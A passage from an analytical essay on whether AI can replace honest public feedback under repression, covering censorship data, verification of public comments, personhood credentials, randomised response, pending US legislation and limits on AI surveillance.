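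*Spirals of Delusion* (Farrell, Newman and Wallace, 2022) replies that such systems will repeat a ruler's mistakes, because they learn from data that fear and ambition have already distorted. Officials will try to improve any number their careers depend on. After the SARS outbreak of 2003, China built an online system for reporting diseases. But when a similar illness appeared in Wuhan in late 2019, local officials punished a doctor who had warned about it and kept telling Beijing that there were no new cases, so even a clever algorithm would have received false data.

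Officials can also corrupt data from automatic systems. During the pandemic, China gave people a colour-coded health status on their phones that determined whether they could travel. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) describes how, during a banking scandal in Henan province in 2022, local officials reportedly turned depositors' codes red to stop them from travelling to protest. Anyone in Beijing who used those codes to track infections would have mistaken angry depositors for sick people.

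Mistakes can then reinforce themselves. If police use arrest records to predict who is dangerous, the software will send officers back to the groups they already suspect, and the new arrests will seem to confirm the prediction. This happens in democracies too, but Farrell and colleagues argue that the people affected have a better chance of exposing it there.

Their argument is weaker for data such as train tickets, which local officials don't write and few patients would falsify. But a train ticket doesn't show why a patient travelled. The patient may have left because of a falsified waiting list, rude nurses or a better surgeon elsewhere. To find out, somebody has to ask, and the patient has to feel safe enough to answer honestly. A government that only wants to prevent unrest may not care about the reason, and facial recognition seems to have helped Chinese police with that narrower task.

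### Testing AI on censored text

Some of the most direct evidence comes from the political scientist Eddie Yang. *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain’t what it’s cracked up to be* (Farrell, 2023) describes how Yang scored the political sensitivity of 10 million posts from the Chinese social media site Weibo, using a model from a Chinese social media company. Yang then tested how well AI could learn to recognise sensitive posts. Adding more Weibo data barely helped, because it came from the same cautious users. Adding posts by Chinese speakers on Twitter, where the Chinese government could not censor them, improved accuracy significantly.

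Yang calls this the authoritarian data problem. According to Yang's summary, *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*, AI censorship became less accurate as repression increased, particularly during political crises. The government most needs censorship during a crisis, when people start saying things that were rare in the software's training data. In November 2022, people protesting against China's pandemic restrictions held up blank sheets of paper, which contained no forbidden words to detect.

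Foreign data also has limits for training censorship software. Law, a former Hong Kong legislator and democracy activist, notes that people inside China use puns and coded phrases that seldom appear on Western sites, so companies still need human censors for ambiguous posts. He advises Chinese speakers abroad to write plainly so that the software doesn't learn these phrases from their posts.

Censorship also changes what AI learns about politics. Yang and Roberts (2021), in *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias*, compared word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers based on the words that appear near it. They trained one set on Baidu Baike, a censored Chinese online encyclopedia, and another on Chinese-language Wikipedia, which China regularly blocks. The two sets associated very different adjectives with subjects such as democracy, freedom and collective action. A government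 that used the Baidu Baike set to judge the mood of public comments could mistake the censors' attitudes for the public's.

*Intentional Control of Type I Error over Unconscious Data Distortion* shows that software can, in principle, correct for missing text if the rate of distortion is known. Suppose 40 of every 100 posts would be critical, and half of those disappear. Only 20 of the remaining 80 posts, or 25 percent, are critical. If the program is given the missing share, it can double the 20 and recover the true figure of 40 percent. A government may know how many posts its censors deleted, but not how many people decided against writing. If the missing share of critical posts could be anything from 20 to 80 percent, the true level of criticism could be anywhere from about 29 to 63 percent.

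These results do not settle whether AI can replace public feedback. Yang tested whether software could recognise forbidden posts, which is different from estimating how many people are unhappy. The benefit of Twitter data suggests that newer language models, which are trained on large amounts of foreign text, may be less affected by Chinese censorship. But a government that censors its own models could lose some of that advantage. Jennifer Pan, another of the researchers behind the 2013 study, told Truex that the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek had erased a whole conversation about visiting the Great Wall when Mao Zedong came up.

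Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that even much better AI will not solve the problem, because dissidents are rare, people change their behaviour to avoid detection, and officials distort the data. Because dissidents are rare, a search for them produces many false alarms. Their rarity matters less when a ruler wants to know what share of the country is angry, since errors about individuals can partly cancel out. Evasion and distortion are harder to overcome, because they can push all the errors in the same direction.

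### Silence until the next election

The dictator's dilemma gives elected politicians less reason for restraint than it gives dictators, because politicians may need to keep a problem hidden for only a few months. Suppose a hidden hospital scandal has a 4 percent chance of becoming public each month. A dictator who plans to rule for ten more years has a 99 percent chance of facing it. A minister six months from an election has only a 22 percent chance of facing it before the vote. If she then retires or loses, her successor has to deal with the scandal.

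Some corrupt Brazilian mayors benefited by chance because their audits came out too late for voters to consider. A politician who could delay a damaging report until after the vote would get the same advantage without having to persuade anyone that the report was false.

An elected politician who weakened a public complaints office would still have some sources of information that a dictator lacks. People who are afraid to complain about one ministry may talk to a rival party, a newspaper or her own party's pollster. She can therefore pay for private polls and remain better informed than the voters. Dictators also run secret opinion surveys, but their respondents have more reason to lie.

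Political rivals and reporters make it harder to keep a scandal quiet, at least when it is national. They may take no interest in a falsified list at one small hospital, where the managers do not stand for election and may stay for decades. The managers' ignorance would harm patients before it could harm the managers themselves.

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics*, Farrell and a co-author examine research that proposes using AI to improve or even replace the ways democracies gather opinions. An accurate prediction of what voters want could help an honest government. But it would not remove a dishonest one, whereas losing an election does, even if that government already knew what the public thought.

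A politician who wins an election by closing a feedback channel to hide a scandal may find it dangerous to reopen the channel afterwards. *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?* models a related problem in autocracies. Repression makes a ruler safer for the moment but gives him more to lose if he falls, so he chooses loyal subordinates over competent ones and becomes more likely to make a serious mistake. An elected leader who has much to hide could face similar incentives. Restoring an honest complaints office would keep her better informed, but it might also uncover evidence that could be used to prosecute her.

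## Safeguards and the conflict between verification and anonymity

A government that wants honest feedback can stop fake submissions by making everyone prove who they are. An office that checked a passport before accepting each complaint would receive few fake ones, but it would also hold a list of everyone who had complained. A nurse who reported a falsified waiting list would have to trust that her managers would never see the list of complainants.

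In the earlier example of 1,000 supervised offices, 85 of the 100 abusive offices set off no alarm when witnesses were afraid, compared with 20 when fabricated complaints flooded the channel. Identity checks that ended the fabrication but frightened witnesses just as much would therefore leave far more abuse unreported.

In *Personhood credentials*, Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024) warn that institutions overwhelmed by AI accounts may resort to such checks anyway. They note that Chinese authorities had proposed a national system linking people's online activity to their legal identities. They also find faults in the lighter checks that websites already use. AI can solve the puzzles meant to keep bots out, and anyone can rent virtual phone numbers. Fees exclude poor people. A selfie with a driving licence reveals more than a website needs, and AI can fake it.

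### Asking a few of the senders

An office with 20,000 signed emails can choose 50 at random, phone or write to the people named, and ask whether they sent or authorised the message. If 10 percent of the emails carry stolen or invented names, the chance that the sample contains none of them is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5 percent. The total number of emails hardly affects this chance, so a sample of 50 would work almost as well for 200,000.

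In Lupia and McCubbins's model, the expected penalty for lying depends on the chance that someone checks. A single false email has only a 0.25 percent chance of being in the sample, so its sender has little to fear. But if an organiser sends 2,000 of them, the sample will almost certainly include at least one. Penalties should therefore deter organisers far better than individual senders.

Calling the senders might take a few days of staff time, and it exposes them very little, since they have already given their names. The main weakness is that people may not answer. The South Coast air district heard back from only five of the 172 senders it contacted. The office also needs contact details from a source other than the campaign it is checking, and it cannot use this method on anonymous complaints.

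### Proving that someone is a person

A personhood credential is a digital proof that its holder is a distinct human, designed not to reveal which one. Adler and colleagues leave the technical design open, but a common one works like this:

1. A woman visits an issuer, such as a tax office, and shows that she is a real person, usually by appearing there or producing a physical document.
2. The issuer checks that it has not given her a credential before.
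3. Her phone creates a secret number, and the issuer signs it digitally without seeing it.
4. When a website asks for proof, her phone sends a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method of showing that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Here the statement is that the issuer signed her secret number.
5. Her phone also sends a pseudonym, calculated from the secret number and the name of the service.

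The last step prevents one person from posing as many. The calculation is

pseudonym = F(secret number, name of service)

where F is a function that is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. An agency could treat each proposed rule as a separate service. If she commented twice on the same rule, both comments would carry the same pseudonym and the agency could count her once. Her comments on two different rules would carry pseudonyms that nobody could connect. Adler and colleagues require this to hold even if the issuer and the websites pool their records.

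Credentials would make fabrication more expensive. They would not make it impossible, because people can sell or lend them. At a hypothetical price of $20 each, 20,000 credentials would cost $400,000, while AI could write 20,000 emails for less than $10. Adler and colleagues propose requiring holders to verify themselves again periodically, so that a borrowed credential stops working. A credential also doesn't show who wrote a comment, so a lobbying firm could still get its comments accepted by persuading 20,000 real people to click a button.

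The issuer could refuse to renew the credentials of people it disliked, shutting them out of every website that required a credential. People without official papers might never get one. A dishonest government could also issue credentials to people who do not exist, and the privacy protections would make these fake credentials hard to find. In a country of 50 million adults, 50,000 invented people would be only 0.1 percent, too few to stand out against a population estimate but enough to outnumber the real respondents in most consultations. The issuer could also supply software that secretly revealed who was using it, so outside experts would need to inspect the code.

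Adler and colleagues suggest having several issuers so that no single one controls access. But each issuer can check only its own records. If a website accepted credentials from five issuers, one person could collect one from each and speak five times. Adding issuers therefore gives a country more protection against a bad one but weakens the limit of one voice per person.

Some related systems exist. Adler and colleagues point to a Person Credential in British Columbia. *Personhood Credentials* (2025), a later design study with the same title as their paper, describes using iris scans to confirm that each person is unique. Neither work tests whether credentials keep fake participants out of a public consultation.

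### Choosing people at random

Pollsters who draw names at random from a list of addresses know whom they selected, so they don't have to work out which of 20,000 volunteers are real. They can still store names separately from answers and publish only totals.

Respondents may still fear that someone will see their answers. A technique from the 1960s called randomised response reduces that risk. Suppose a pollster asks whether an official has ever demanded a bribe from them. Each person privately tosses a coin. If it lands heads, she answers truthfully. If it lands tails, she tosses again and answers yes for heads and no for tails. If *p* is the true share of people who faced such a demand, the share who answer yes will be

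0.5*p* + 0.25

If 40 percent answer yes, *p* is 30 percent. The pollster learns this without learning much about any one respondent. A person who faced a demand has a 75 percent chance of answering yes, and anyone else has a 25 percent chance, so a yes has a likelihood ratio of only 3. But the estimate is less precise, with the margin of error for 1,000 respondents rising from about 3 points to about 6.

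Randomised response is a simple case of differential privacy, which adds calculated noise to data so that no individual's record changes the result much. Barez, Friend and colleagues, in *Toward Resisting AI-Enabled Authoritarianism*, want researchers to make such methods work in large AI systems, so that states gain less from collecting personal records. They acknowledge that stronger privacy causes more errors, and that such methods cannot stop a government from requiring people to install cameras.

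Random samples measure common opinions well but usually miss rare abuses. If a hospital has mistreated 100 people in a city of a million, a poll of 1,000 residents has only about a 10 percent chance of including any of them. An inspector who drew 50 names at random from the hospital's own list of 1,000 patients would have a more than 99 percent chance of including at least one victim, provided that the list was complete and the hospital did not choose the names. McCubbins and Schwartz would call this a patrol, and it works even if every patient is too frightened to complain first.

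Citizens' assemblies invite randomly selected people to discuss a question as well as answer it. Organisers balance those who accept by traits such as age and region, and have them hear experts and debate over several weekends. Because members meet in person, software can't pose as one of them. In 2017, 64 percent of Ireland's assembly of 99 citizens voted to allow abortion without restriction as to reasons. The following year, 66 percent of voters approved removing the country's constitutional ban. The two votes were on different questions, and the assembly may have influenced the public, but its view was clearly not a fringe one.

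Assemblies have weaknesses too. In early 2018, organisers in Ireland discovered that a recruiter had filled seven places through personal contacts instead of random selection. Whoever sets the questions and picks the experts can steer the discussion, and a chatbot can still argue with members at home. An assembly is also far too slow and expensive for deciding most furnace rules or managing one hospital's waiting list.

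### Weighing arguments instead of counting them

An agency that judges comments only by what they contain doesn't need to know how many people sent them. American law is already close to this approach, since it treats comments as information rather than votes. Marcum and Paine (2026), who both used to answer public comments in federal jobs, warn in *How Many Comments is a Lot?* that a large total can hide the few comments with information that could improve a rule.

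That problem is growing. Marcum and Paine counted an average of about 46,000 published comments a year on federal rulemaking from 2000 to 2007, compared with 1.52 million a year from 2016 to 2025. The data cover 19.77 million comments across 62,432 proceedings, an average of about 317 per proceeding, but few proceedings are near that average because a small number attract enormous responses.

If an agency weighs arguments instead of counting comments, people can comment anonymously, because whether a calculation is correct doesn't depend on who sends it. Staff still have to check that the studies a comment cites exist. Judging arguments also gives the agency more discretion than counting does, and an agency that dislikes an argument can call it weak. Elected politicians also have a legitimate interest in how many people hold a view, but they can learn that from a random survey.

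### Pending changes to federal comments

In July 2026, Representative Clay Higgins, a Louisiana Republican, introduced H.R. 9643, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Comment Integrity and Management Act* (2026). The original text would require federal agencies to verify "to the greatest extent possible" that a human being submitted each electronic comment. Agencies would also have to label comments that belong to a mass campaign and publish a policy on handling mass and computer-generated comments. The White House's budget office would have 240 days to issue guidance.

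The original bill would also have let agencies post one sample of a mass comment along with the number of copies, which would have tidied the public record but made it harder for outsiders to check whether the copies were alike or who had signed them. The committee's chairman, James Comer, offered a replacement, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9643* (2026), that drops this option.

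The bill concerns who submits a comment, so people could still have a chatbot draft theirs. But one person could also submit 10,000 comments under 10,000 names and pass a test for being human. The bill defines mass comments as identical or "substantively identical", and agencies would have to decide whether that covers copies that AI has thoroughly reworded. The bill also does not specify a method of verification. The budget office could recommend anything from a simple puzzle to a check of official documents, so how much privacy commenters lose would depend largely on its guidance.

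The House Oversight Committee's *Markup Wrap Up* (2026) reports that the committee approved the bill on 22 July. Higgins said he had changed it to meet Democrats' concerns, but according to Legis1, the vote was 24 to 19, with all Republican votes in favour and all Democratic votes against. In August, LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2026) still listed that vote as the latest action.

The Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal agency that recommends improvements in how other agencies work, is moving more slowly. Notice & Comment's *ACUS Update* (2026) describes the conference's project on how agencies receive, analyse and answer comments, including with AI. On 26 October the conference asked the public for views by 28 December 2026, a request listed in PolicyRisk's *Gov Wants Tips on Faster App Decisions*. The conference's members will not consider the results until December 2027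 or June 2028, and agencies do not have to follow its recommendations. Meanwhile, as SEJ notes, President Trump's 2025 AI Action Plan calls for agencies to adopt AI faster.

### Signed photographs and anonymous documents

Content provenance is a record of where a picture or recording came from. Under C2PA, the main industry standard, a camera calculates a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. The camera can add the time and the device, then sign the record with a cryptographic key. Anyone who receives the file can check the signature.

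A valid signature shows that a particular device or program produced the file, but someone can still point a signing camera at a screen showing a fake. Many websites also strip the provenance record when people upload pictures. Provenance also does not prevent false majorities. Adler and colleagues describe many fake accounts that only repost real people's words, so there is no AI-generated content to detect.

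Widespread signing could also harm people who have good reasons not to sign. Suppose half the pictures of a crackdown are genuine and no fake carries a signature. If 10 percent of the genuine pictures are signed, an unsigned picture still has a 47 percent chance of being real. If 90 percent are signed, the chance falls to 9 percent. The woman in Tehran who was afraid to photograph blood on her street would probably not want a file that recorded her phone and location. She would do better to send the original to a news organisation she trusted, which could check it and publish a copy under its own signature.

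Whistleblowers can use intermediaries in the same way. Many news organisations run SecureDrop, a system that sources reach through Tor, a network that hides their computers' location. Each source gets a random codename, so she can return to answer questions without giving her name. Reporters check her documents instead. They might ask for ten case numbers from a falsified waiting list and compare the dates with letters the patients received.

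Using an anonymous drop box takes much more work than reading email, and anyone can fill it with AI-generated forgeries. It also can't help a source who has already downloaded the documents under her own login.

Federal employees can also report abuses to inspectors general, the watchdogs inside American agencies. On the day it approved the comment bill, the House Oversight Committee advanced H.R. 9725, which would abolish the council that coordinates the inspectors general and transfer some of its duties to the White House budget office. Higgins, the bill's sponsor, calls the council "weaponized" and says a committee within it has been politically biased. The budget office, which is part of the president's staff, would develop standards for inspecting the watchdogs that investigate the president's departments. This could make whistleblowers less willing to trust the inspectors general.

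### Legal limits on surveillance

Laws can make it less dangerous to speak openly, so that people depend less on anonymity. The European Union's AI Act has restricted live facial recognition by police in public places since February 2025. Police may use it only to search for missing people and victims of certain crimes, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or to find suspects in listed crimes with a maximum sentence of at least four years. Attending a banned march would not normally be grounds for using it. Police also need approval from a court or an independent authority, though in urgent cases they can start first if they apply within 24 hours.

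The Act is looser about searching recorded video, which may matter more to protesters because police can take their time. It treats such searches as high-risk instead of banning them and requires a link to a particular crime or threat. These rules were due to take effect in August 2026, but in May 2026 EU negotiators agreed to postpone them until December 2027. Other data protection law still applies in the meantime. The Act also exempts national security, and Barez and colleagues argue that this leaves room for disputes over what it allows. They add that courts have tended to review live facial recognition at protests only months later, too late for anyone who stayed home out of fear of it.

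The United States has no comparable federal law. *Stop the Chill* (2026), by the AI policy campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes that Congress bar any police agency that receives federal money from using AI to analyse the sentiment of whole populations' online speech. It gives examples that should worry both parties. In 2021 the US Postal Service used AI tools to track posts on Parler and Telegram about protests against lockdowns and 5G, and in 2025 ICE sought contractors to monitor sentiment on social media.

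The proposal is narrow enough that police could still read a suspect's posts. But it might not cover the State Department's visa reviews, since that department is not mainly a police agency. It also would not stop private groups from compiling lists of protesters and giving them to officials. A broader bill would have stopped agencies from buying personal data they would otherwise need a court order to obtain. It passed the House in April 2024 but not the Senate.

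### When a developer refuses

Companies that build AI can also forbid customers to use it for surveillance. In early 2026, the US Defense Department demanded that Anthropic let it use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. In February, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the department moved to label the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued. In March, a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures, but in April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a separate designation while it considered the case.

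The department said that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans and that such surveillance was illegal anyway. It also argued, reasonably, that elected governments, not their suppliers, should decide how to use a lawful tool. Anthropic answered that the law has fallen behind. Agencies can legally buy records of people's movements and browsing, and AI can combine these into a detailed picture of almost anyone's life. A promise to stay within the law therefore rules out less surveillance than it seems to.

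One company's refusal does not bind other companies. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department within hours of the break, and later added wording against intentional domestic surveillance of Americans. An agency can also run a freely available model on its own computers, with no supplier to object. The public learned what was in dispute because Anthropic refused, and the refusal caused the government some difficulty. But a company's restriction is a poor substitute for a law, because a government can avoid it by changing suppliers.

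### Verifying people without learning who they are

Elections solved the conflict between verification and anonymity long before computers. An official checks the voter's name against a list, and the voter then marks a ballot that nobody can trace to her. The table shows how far each of the seven channels can keep these two steps separate.

| Channel | Can someone verify the speaker without learning who it is? | Why |
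|---|---|---|
| Elections | Yes | Officials check the voter, not the ballot |
| Protest | Yes, unless police use facial recognition | Anyone can see that the crowd is real |
| Public comment | In principle | Personhood credentials could give each commenter one pseudonym per proposal |
| Polls | Mostly | The pollster knows whom it chose, but can keep names apart from answers |
| The press | Readers can, but reporters often cannot | A reporter can confirm a source and withhold the name |
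| Complaints | Seldom | An office can't correct a patient's record without knowing whose it is |
| Whistleblowing | Seldom | The evidence itself may point to the source |

Separation works best when many people could have sent the same message. A credential held by 40 million people hides each holder among all the others. But if only two accountants have seen a memo, publishing it makes both of them suspects, however good the cryptography is. A patient who wants her operation rescheduled has to give somebody her name, and at best an ombudsman will keep it from the staff she accuses.

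Routine inspections can make such people harder to identify. Suppose there is a 2 percent chance that someone at a hospital has tipped off the inspectors this year, and a tip always leads to a visit. If inspectors visit only after tips, managers who see them arrive know that somebody talked. If inspectors also visit a random 10 percent of the hospitals without tips, managers who see them arrive should put the chance of an informant at only about 17 percent.
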